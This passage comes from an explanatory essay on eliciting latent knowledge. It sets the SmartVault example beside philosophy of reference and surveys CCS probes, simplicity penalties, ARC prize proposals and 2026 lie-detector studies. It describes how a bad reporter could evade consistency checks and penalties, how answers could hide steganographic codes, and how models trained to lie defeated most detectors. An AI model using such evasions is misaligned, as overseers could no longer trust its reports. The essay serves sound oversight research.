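They also tried to mislead the models by showing them wrong answers before each question. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging for elicitation, because the probe found correct answers in a model whose output had become less reliable.

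However, the method does not show which of the probe's two verdicts means "true", because the loss is the same if the probe reverses every answer. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and took the better result. They suggested that sentences joined by "and" could identify the correct reading without labels.

### Many things are as coherent as knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge at all. Choose any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, however arbitrary. Let the probe output *h* for the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "No" text. The two probabilities sum to one and the smaller of them is zero, so the loss is zero:

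$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The loss is zero in all 100 scenarios whether *h* is the human simulator's answer about the diamond or the direct translator's.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. On each question where a probe disagrees with an arbitrary target, one can replace both of its probabilities with one minus their values. The new probe matches the target on every question and has the same loss as the old one, under a version of the loss that treats the two answers symmetrically.

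The theorems show that bad probes can have a very low loss, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to compute most arbitrary rules from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

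No real dataset contains such a distraction, so they also tried a more natural one. They told the model that a character called Alice was an expert on film reviews, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. In another experiment, Alice answered a few example questions correctly but always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics.

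Alice's beliefs and those of the people who watch the SmartVault's video are as coherent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect later methods too, since representing what various people believe helps a model predict human text. The probe in their film experiment did not find the model's knowledge of the review. They acknowledge that it may not have tracked Alice's beliefs either, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt.

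In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied CCS to plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On the 30b version of the LLaMA model, the probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers examined, the probes had learned which sentences contained a negation. Subtracting the averages had not removed this information. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even if the subtraction removes the most prominent difference, the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

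Adding more logical checks would not be enough to repair the method. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that two probabilities always add up to one: the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed. A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the negation test. Checking the other laws of probability would rule out some probes that track something other than truth, but many would remain.

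### Comparing answers across situations

One could also require a reporter's answers to make sense together across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter whose answers show patterns a person would find suspicious, and give a numerical example.

Suppose that a robber tries to take the diamond and the vault stops them only 1% of the time. Some of the AI's plans involve repeatedly accessing one location in memory. People can see this but don't consider it important, and put the chance of camera tampering at 1%. The predictor has learned that this repeated access corrupts the camera 49% of the time, so under these plans the diamond looks safe on camera about half the time.

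The human simulator has to explain all these safe-looking diamonds as a person would. Tampering and a successful defence seem equally likely to a person, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the video. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and the two coincide about 0.5% of the time, as expected of independent events. The missing overlap in the human simulator's answers suggests that it is inferring the causes from the video.

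This improves on CCS because it exploits a specific difference between the two reporters and doesn't require anyone to know where the diamond is in any particular case. But Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that could defeat it. It starts with the human simulator's answers, identifies which correlations would look suspicious, and adjusts the answers to remove them while still accounting for the video. To do this it needs information about roughly how people's expectations are wrong, but it might get this from a model only twice as large as the human one, rather than from the whole of a vastly larger predictor. It could then take less computation than honest translation, so penalties for computation might not exclude it.

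They suspect some such cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. But they say their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might yet make honesty easier than cheating. So the proposal has not failed as clearly as CCS did, but nobody can rely on it without knowing that cheating is harder than honesty.

### Should a language model be coherent?

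All these methods assume that a machine's beliefs are largely coherent. Hofweber et al. (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of coherence do not generally apply to a model that has only learned to predict text. Unlike a belief, which is defective if it is false, an internal state of such a model is defective only if it leads to poor predictions of text. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, and learning that text well may not require consistency.

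Hofweber and colleagues think this changes when developers train a model to be truthful, because the training gives its states the aim of being true. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that anyone who aims at truth should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 both to a sentence and to its negation. Exactly one of these is true, so the model's total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it gave 0.5 to each, its error would be 0.5, whichever was true. Joyce proved that every set of probabilities that breaks the laws has a rival that obeys them and has a lower error, whatever the facts are.

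Levinstein and Herrmann argue that we cannot infer how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. A language model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, and they think experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether a model's states ought to be coherent and the other is about whether they might be. An interpreter needs only the possibility of coherence. The SmartVault's predictor is also a better candidate for coherence than a language model, since it learns from video of a world without contradictions. But training for truthfulness would not help the owner much. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the raters believe to be true,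 and a human simulator supplies exactly that.

They also define how strongly a model believes something. Ask the model whether *p* is the case, and let *a* be the total probability it gives to ways of agreeing and *d* the total for ways of disagreeing:

$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{a}{a + d}$$

If the model gives 60% to "yes" and 20% to "no", counting similar answers with each, its credence is 0.75. The paper proposing this definition states that it does not cover models that can lie, so it cannot solve a problem in which the system's answers may differ from what it knows.

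### Four standards for a belief

Too many representations that aren't beliefs can pass a test of accuracy alone or coherence alone, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose combining these standards with two others. A representation inside a model can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Remaining difficulty |
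|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs we decode are mostly true where the model should know the answer. | Many other properties coincide with truth on the questions we can label. |
| Coherence | They are roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences built with "and" or "not". | The beliefs of other people are coherent too. |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across different subjects. | Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models can encode truth differently for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements. |
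| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to produce its output. | Nobody has a full account of how a large model produces its output. |

Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly connect accuracy with Davidson's charity, and like Davidson they start with easy cases. They would test a model on settled facts and leave out claims such as "humans have free will" or "string theory is correct". For the SmartVault, this means scoring the reporters only on scenes that people understand. If the owner could exclude all 10 hidden thefts, both reporters would score 90 out of 90. Excluding the thefts removes charity's bias towards the human simulator but gives no reason to choose the direct translator.

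Uniform representation is supposed to let a probe that works on questions we can check also work on questions we cannot. If the predictor represented the diamond's location in the same way in all 100 scenarios, a probe that had found this representation in the ordinary scenes would also work in the others. But the predictor could represent "what a viewer would believe" just as uniformly, so the owner would still have to know which of the two the probe had found.

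The remaining standard, use, does more to separate them. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, because he invests on the opposite view. To test for use, researchers can change a representation from "true" to "false" and check whether the model's performance suffers as expected.

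In the SmartVault, altering the state that represents the missing diamond should change the predictor's forecasts, including what the camera would show if the tampering stopped. Altering a conclusion that the human simulator reached on its own would not change them. The test is harder to apply if the predictor also represents what the viewers believe, perhaps to forecast when a guard will enter the room. Its forecasts then depend on both representations, and the owner has to decide which one functions as the predictor's own belief.

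### Truth probes in 2026

Levinstein and Herrmann had also found in 2023 that correct labels do not guarantee a good probe. They trained probes on true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts left out of the training data. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and a different set of negations to the training data, accuracy rose to only 53% to 60%.

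Researchers now use such probes mostly as lie detectors and test them on a wider range of cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a probe for each of four language models. It counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. It also checks the probes on other kinds of lie, since a probe may detect only the kind it was trained on. The labels are sensible, but they rely on questions whose answers people know, so they include nothing like the 10 hidden thefts.

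Role-play more closely tests whether a probe detects a model's own beliefs or someone else's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers were both given under the same character's prompt. Farquhar and colleagues' worry about simulated characters therefore applies well beyond CCS.

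A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can do this reliably. The owner of the SmartVault can reduce this risk by asking direct yes-or-no questions.

In the most demanding test, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified these beliefs in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When models lied because a prompt told them to, four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

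Only a detector that read the chain of thought still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over honest and dishonest replies. It did so partly because Cooney had selected the test cases by reading the same kind of text to verify the model's beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The SmartVault's predictor is an even harder case, because it outputs video and writes no chain of thought that anyone could check a probe against.

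## Can simplicity choose between rival mappings?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The same preference might rule out perverse dictionaries, such as the permuted one that makes "the diamond" refer to the camera and adjusts every predicate to compensate. Philosophers who use simplicity this way want words to refer to simple things, whereas developers who penalise complicated reporters want the reporter to be a simple program, and these two demands can favour different mappings.

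### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, answered Putnam by arguing that some things are better candidates for reference than others, whatever speakers intend. The members of some classes, such as electrons, really resemble each other, but most classes are arbitrary collections. *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) gives an example of an arbitrary object, made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Lewis calls a thing or class eligible to the extent that its boundaries follow real similarities and differences. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words.

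Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. "Grue" things are a less natural class still. On one definition of this invented word, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Lewis thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these.

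The correct interpretation best balances eligibility and fit with what speakers say. Electrons are far more eligible than cats, but "cat" still refers to cats because hardly anything people say about cats is true of electrons.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, turns this into a calculation. Take a language whose only predicates, apart from some logical vocabulary, stand for perfectly natural properties. In this language, write the shortest definition of whatever each word refers to, and add up the lengths:

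$$\text{ineligibility} = \sum_{\text{words } w} \text{length of the shortest definition of what } w \text{ refers to}$$

A permuted interpretation should score worse on simplicity than the ordinary one, because its definition of "white" has to include the permutation as well as whiteness. Simplicity can therefore distinguish between two interpretations that agree on the truth of every sentence.

Lewis used the same idea to interpret thoughts. Suppose we assign Karl a probability and a desirability for every possible world, and group together the worlds that match in all his evidence and behaviour. What he has reason to do depends only on certain totals for each group, so we can swap the values of two worlds in a group without changing how well we explain his behaviour. Lewis points out that every decent world has a counterpart in which everything Karl never observes is horribly nasty. If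 we swap the values of these two worlds, we interpret Karl as wanting the nasty one, and this interpretation fits his behaviour just as well.

Lewis excludes such interpretations by adding to charity a presumption that people have fairly natural beliefs and desires. His example, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is someone doing arithmetic who might intend either to add or to "quadd". Quadding gives the same results as adding for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds some large bound. If the person has never gone beyond the bound, nothing they have done favours adding. Adding is still the default interpretation because quadding is less natural. The person could intend to quadd, but only by doing or thinking something special.

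This constraint rules out wild reinterpretations but not Quine's original ones. In a footnote, Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He expected some indeterminacy of reference to remain and thought a sensible realist should accept it.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam's answer to causal theories of reference also applies to naturalness. Suppose we add to our total theory the sentence "The word 'cat' refers to an eligible class". A perverse interpretation can make "cat" refer to some miscellaneous class and make "eligible" apply to that class too. The new sentence is then true even though "cat" still refers to the wrong things. On this view, the proposed constraint is just more theory that can be reinterpreted.

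Lewis replies that his constraint requires words to refer to eligible things. It does not require a sentence about eligibility to come out true. Similarly, a bridge that can bear ten tonnes does not get stronger if people start to use "tonne" for a larger weight.

Lewis also explains why Putnam's challenge seems unanswerable. A sceptic can ask how the words in any account of reference got their own reference, and can repeat the question after each answer. The account may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the constraint it describes. Lewis blames the impasse on the rules of debate, which favour sceptics even when they are wrong. He thinks the deeper reason for the objection is Putnam's assumption that only our own interpreting could make words refer. If that were so, any constraint would hold only because we had stipulated it, and the stipulation would indeed be more theory.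 Lewis therefore rejects the assumption.

The reply defeats the objection that no constraint could work, but it doesn't show that naturalness is the right constraint. Lewis supports naturalness partly by elimination, since he is sure that words have fairly determinate reference and thinks something must explain this. The blog post *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) attributes a further difficulty to Tim Button and Jared Warren, which is how we could recognise where the natural divisions lie. Someone who only wants to know what makes an interpretation correct perhaps doesn't need to recognise them, but a developer who has to choose a reporter does.

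### Whose measure of naturalness?

The length of a definition depends on the language we write it in. Williams recalls an example from Lewis's discussion of laws of nature. For any physical theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate *F* that means "is such that the theory holds". The whole theory then shrinks to "Something is *F*". Lewis prevented this by allowing only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

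But nobody knows how to define shoes or string in the vocabulary of microphysics, and Williams suspects that Lewis's measure would give wrong results even if someone could. One alternative is to measure the length of definitions in English. Suppose French speakers use "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green. Because English has a short word for green, the measure would bias the interpretation of "vert" towards green. It would also give wrong interpretations for creatures whose surroundings are full of things that English has no words for.

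Another option is to treat comparisons of naturalness as basic instead of defining them by length. But an interpreter has to rank whole interpretations, and comparisons of single words may not produce a ranking. Williams imagines interpretations A, B and C of a language with three predicates. A is more natural than B on two of the predicates, B is more natural than C on two, and C is more natural than A on two, so none comes out best.

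The choice of language could also determine which of the two reporters simplicity favours. In the terms of physics, the position of a diamond is much easier to define than a person's belief about it, so Lewis's measure favours connecting "The diamond is in the vault" to the diamond. But if the predictor has a single variable for what the guard will believe and represents the diamond only as a vast arrangement of atoms, then connecting the sentence to the guard's belief is simpler in the predictor's own terms. Developers can measure simplicity relative to the predictor's variables, but nobody can yet measure it as Lewis intended.

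### Penalising the reporter

Christiano and colleagues examine several ways to make training prefer the direct translator. Each adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the labelled answers} + \text{penalty on the reporter}$$

Since the direct translator and the human simulator answer all the labelled questions equally well, training should select whichever has the smaller penalty.

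The obvious approach is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's net. A developer could increase the direct translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, because each translator would then need just a few concepts, while each simulator would still need the whole human model.

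But as the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, while the translation can get longer without any clear limit. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but if it uses molecules, atoms or fields, the reporter has to build people out of smaller and smaller pieces. The lengths below are invented to show the effect.

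| What the predictor's variables describe | Direct translator (lines of code) | Human simulator (lines of code) | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 1,400,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

In the last row there is still a determinate, correct translation, but a preference for simplicity no longer selects it. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not very realistic and that there cannot be new layers of physics forever. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough for translation to be complex. This is a serious weakness for elicitation, because the penalty is most likely to fail on the powerful predictors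 for which people most need it.

A penalty on computation time does somewhat better, because the human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. With a huge predictor, looking up those conclusions might still take more computation than simulating a person, especially if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about. Harder questions would help only if the direct translator could answer them with less computation than the human simulator. An encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that some set of questions gives the direct translator a lasting speed advantage, so they consider this approach more hopeful than penalising complexity.

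Another penalty depends on the order of the predictor's computations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last, but the direct translator can read earlier results. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond will be gone, while the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether anything on the video will reveal the theft.

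Now suppose that the robber first tampers undetectably with the camera, and will steal the diamond only if the theft would go unnoticed. After computing the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but its results already imply that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. It would answer "yes" before the direct translator had an answer, and so receive a smaller penalty.

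Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense in a net that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it would work with any predictor that represented video in the same way. But a bad reporter could escape the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, simulating a human when attached to that predictor and giving nonsensical answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe. A detailed simulation of physics can have an enormous number of nodes and still follow a few simple laws, so a bad reporter attached to one could evade both this penalty and the complexity penalty.

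These counterexamples are thought experiments about predictors that might exist. They show that a penalty offers no guarantee, but not that it would fail on the networks developers actually train.

### The 2022 prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000. The main prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, but it then described further counterexamples to those proposals.

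Many entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with things the video hides, as the direct translator's do. But a bad reporter could use the predictor's activations as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without depending on the diamond.

To rule out random answers, developers could require the answers to help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter might then hide information in its wording (steganography). Limiting it to short answers would make this harder, but it could still use its answers to questions the video does not settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to encode information. The centre counted the possibility of such a code as a substantial extra assumption, because the code might take too much computation.

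Sam Marks proposed requiring small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of diamond thefts, the thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports the diamond missing every time, but the human simulator abruptly changes its answer when the screen goes up too fast to see. The proposal works only if similar activations represent similar worlds. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the world they describe, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

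Several entrants proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. Direct translation might be simplest for the first predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. This fails if the predictor acquires a second way of forecasting without going through intermediate steps, as when a model of the Game of Life that tracks objects starts to track cells as well. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the direct translator needs an entirely new set of translations for it. Adding a human simulator may be simpler, and the reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

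The other main proposals met similar difficulties.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that help another model predict human behaviour | The human simulator contains a model of human reasoning. | A scrambled human simulator gives the same answers, but other models cannot extract its human model. |
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | It needs only the activations about the diamond, not the whole video. | Fewer activations may be enough to establish what people will believe than what is true. |
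| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could discard the details needed to work out what people will see. | The compressor can simulate the human first and pass on only the conclusions. |
| Change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, then check its other answers | Changing a real cause should have sensible effects. | The reporter can treat any tampering with one chosen activation as a coded instruction, and simulate a person's answers about the imagined change. |

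Most of these counterexamples rely on the earlier assumption that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. If that is false for a given predictor, many of the proposals might work. Some of the counterexamples also require a bad reporter that uses elaborate tricks, and a developer has less reason to expect training to produce such a reporter than a plain human simulator.

### Wants and plans

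In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) obtained a more general result about the related problem of how an AI could infer what a person wants from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their goals and how they pursue them.

A reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner *p* is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if

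$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows the whole policy π, so further observation cannot help. They then prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The proof is trivial. Their main result is that the natural response, demanding a simple pair, does not help. Suppose Karl bets on horses and steadily loses money. Most people would conclude that he wants to win and overestimates his chances, but several other pairs would produce exactly the same bets.

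| Pair | What Karl wants | How he plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, (*p*, *R*) | To win money | He overestimates his chances. |
| Indifferent, (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing | He does what he does regardless of what he wants. |
| Greedy, (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) | To perform exactly the actions he performs | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. |
| Anti-greedy, (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>) | To avoid exactly the actions he performs | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. |
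| Negated, (−*p*, −*R*) | To lose money | He reverses his goals, then plans as in the intended pair. |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy can therefore be only slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Conversely, a few extra lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. For a small constant *c*, each of these degenerate pairs therefore satisfies

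$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c \quad \text{for every compatible } (p, R)$$

The negated pair is about as simple as the intended one, because it only reverses a sign twice. An AI therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether Karl wants to win or lose money.

The result holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language that abbreviates the intended pair to a single character, much as Lewis's predicate *F* abbreviates a whole theory, but only if they already knew which pair was intended.

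Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and with the order in which questions are asked. The argument is plausible, but even if it is wrong, the negated pair is still a problem.

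They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation or simplicity. One of these is Lewis's presumption that Karl has reasonable desires.

### From preferences to beliefs

Much of the proof also applies to belief and meaning. A speaker's beliefs take the place of the reward function, and a rule that turns beliefs into sentences the speaker accepts takes the place of the planner. An interpretation in which the speaker has no beliefs, and the rule produces the same sentences regardless, is nearly as simple as any other. So is one in which the speaker believes the opposite of everything we would suppose and expresses each belief with the sentence we would take to deny it. An interpreter who knows only which sentences someone accepts therefore needs an assumption such as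 charity, and cannot replace it with a preference for simplicity.

Beliefs are easier to interpret than preferences in one respect, because an interpreter can often check the facts they are about. If we assume that a speaker is usually right about the weather, a few rainy days are enough to reject the reversed interpretation. No similar observation shows what Karl ought to want, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. In the SmartVault, a few labelled scenes would rule out a reporter that reversed every answer, but not the human simulator.

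The two problems also differ in how much complexity a bad interpretation requires. A degenerate pair needs only a few more lines of code than the simplest pair, however simple or complex Karl is. In ELK, the human simulator needs a whole model of a person, so a complexity penalty can still favour the direct translator when the predictor is small. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore does not prove that simplicity must fail in ELK. The argument that simplicity fails as the predictor grows is separate, and it depends on how quickly translation becomes more complex.

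Their theorem also uses only a person's policy, not the process that produces it. The indifferent pair fits everything Karl does, but it implies that changing what he wants would not affect his bets. Someone who could find and alter the relevant states in his brain might discover that this is false.

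## Does seeing inside the machine settle what it believes?

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter never look inside a speaker's head, but engineers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, change any of them, and rerun the network to see what happens. If translation is indeterminate only because Quine's linguist has so little evidence, this access should remove the indeterminacy.

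### Would a brain scan help Quine's linguist?

Quine thought it would not. In 1981 he explained that when he denied that any fact decides between two rival translation manuals, he meant that both are compatible with exactly the same arrangement of elementary particles. A complete scan of every speaker's brain would then not help the linguist choose between them, any more than further conversation would.

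Quine drew this conclusion from his view that meaning goes no further than public use, not from studying brains. Suppose a scan showed that "gavagai" activates the same cells that a speaker uses to follow whole moving objects. Many people would take this as evidence that the word means "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part". Quine could reply that the cells explain how the speaker uses the word but have no bearing on what it means.

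No further measurement would settle that dispute, since both sides agree about the cells. They disagree about whether some principle connects internal states with meanings. Quine's thesis could therefore hold even if the interpreter saw inside the speaker's head, provided there is no correct principle of this kind. Lewis, who gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, thought there was one.

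### From computational facts to beliefs

Chalmers sorts projects of interpretation by the facts they start from. Davidson starts from behaviour, and Lewis from all the physical facts. Research on AI has added computational interpretation, which tries to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings.

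Chalmers proposes thought logging as a concrete goal, which means building one system to list another's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A logger could instead record only active judgements, or let people search for the attitudes they care about. The SmartVault's reporter would be a searchable logger.

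Philosophers call a theory of what gives a mental state its content a "psychosemantics". If we had a complete one, and knew everything about a system's algorithm and surroundings, we could derive its attitudes. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has such a theory, and Quine would deny that any fact could make one correct. Most existing candidates rely on information, use, or both.

According to the principle of information, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned. For example, some cells in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the principle of use, a state represents whatever it directs the system's later processing and behaviour towards. If strengthening a state makes a language model talk about cats, that is some evidence the state represents cats.

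Information-based accounts of meaning work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use-based accounts work better for abstract ideas but often leave several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

### A network that learned Othello

In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other white, and each captures the opponent's discs by enclosing them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict which moves were legal. They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. A probe could detect whether square e4 held a black disc, so the activations carry information about that square.

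Next, they altered the activations so that the probe would read a white disc there instead. The network began to predict moves that suited a white disc, which is evidence that it uses those activations. Chalmers thinks the intervention makes a stronger case than the probe alone that the network represents the disc on e4.

Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, objects that the network might encode the square and the colour separately, and the probe might combine them into "There is a black disc on e4". The network would then contain enough information to determine whether the proposition is true without representing the proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection by looking for the combination inside the network. They trained one probe to find names in a language model's activations, another to find countries, and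 a third to check whether the model had bound a particular name to a particular country, such as Greg to Italy.

Tsvetkov's distinction matters for whether a network has beliefs, but it matters less for eliciting what the network knows. The owner of the SmartVault could use a reporter that assembled separate pieces of information about the diamond, as long as it assembled them correctly.

A probe's results also depend on the categories that researchers train it to find. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the Othello results change greatly if researchers label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. The two labelings give different accounts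 of how the network stores the board, but they imply the same color for every disc.

### Testing an internal "gavagai"

Someone with access to a speaker's brain could try the same methods on Quine's example by studying *G*, the state that becomes active when the speaker says "gavagai". Suppose that on 50 such occasions a rabbit was present 48 times and a storm followed 11 times. *G* would be a much better sign of rabbits than of coming storms.

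Undetached rabbit parts were present on the same 48 occasions, so this correlation cannot rule out that interpretation. But the speaker may have other states, one that is active when they think about parts of animals, perhaps while carving meat, and one for whether something is attached. If neither is active along with *G*, "undetached rabbit part" looks like a poor interpretation, because the speaker isn't using the concepts that make it up.

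A follower of Quine could reinterpret those states too, just as the rival manuals retranslate the words for "same" and "one". But the reinterpretation would have to fit the causes and effects of every state it touched, which is harder than fitting a speaker's answers to a few questions about rabbits. The test provides evidence that a linguist's field notes could not contain, but only for those who accept that information and use determine content.

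However, the test can distinguish two interpretations only in situations where they differ. If they first differ in an unprecedented situation, the result may show what *G* represented all along, or the speaker may be extending an old concept to a new case. The same doubt would arise if a predictor encountered a kind of theft unlike anything in its training.

### Facts outside the machine

Information is a relation between a state and the world, so an interpreter who reads only the state lacks part of what they need. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Your duplicate on that planet uses the word "water" for that liquid, so your duplicate's beliefs differ from yours. Externalism is the view that content depends on surroundings in this way.

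Suppose two predictors have identical weights, but one learned from footage of a real vault and the other from indistinguishable simulated footage. On an externalist view, the same activations represent a diamond in the first predictor and a simulated diamond in the second. Nobody could discover this difference by inspecting the weights.

Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the interpreter's evidence. Where these are unknown, an interpreter can use narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. A description such as "the clear liquid around here" would then replace "water" with little loss. The owner of the SmartVault can supply the facts about the environment, because they know which building the cameras are in. Externalism therefore shows that a system's internals are not enough by themselves to settle what it believes,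 but it does not make translation indeterminate.

### Does the machine have beliefs at all?

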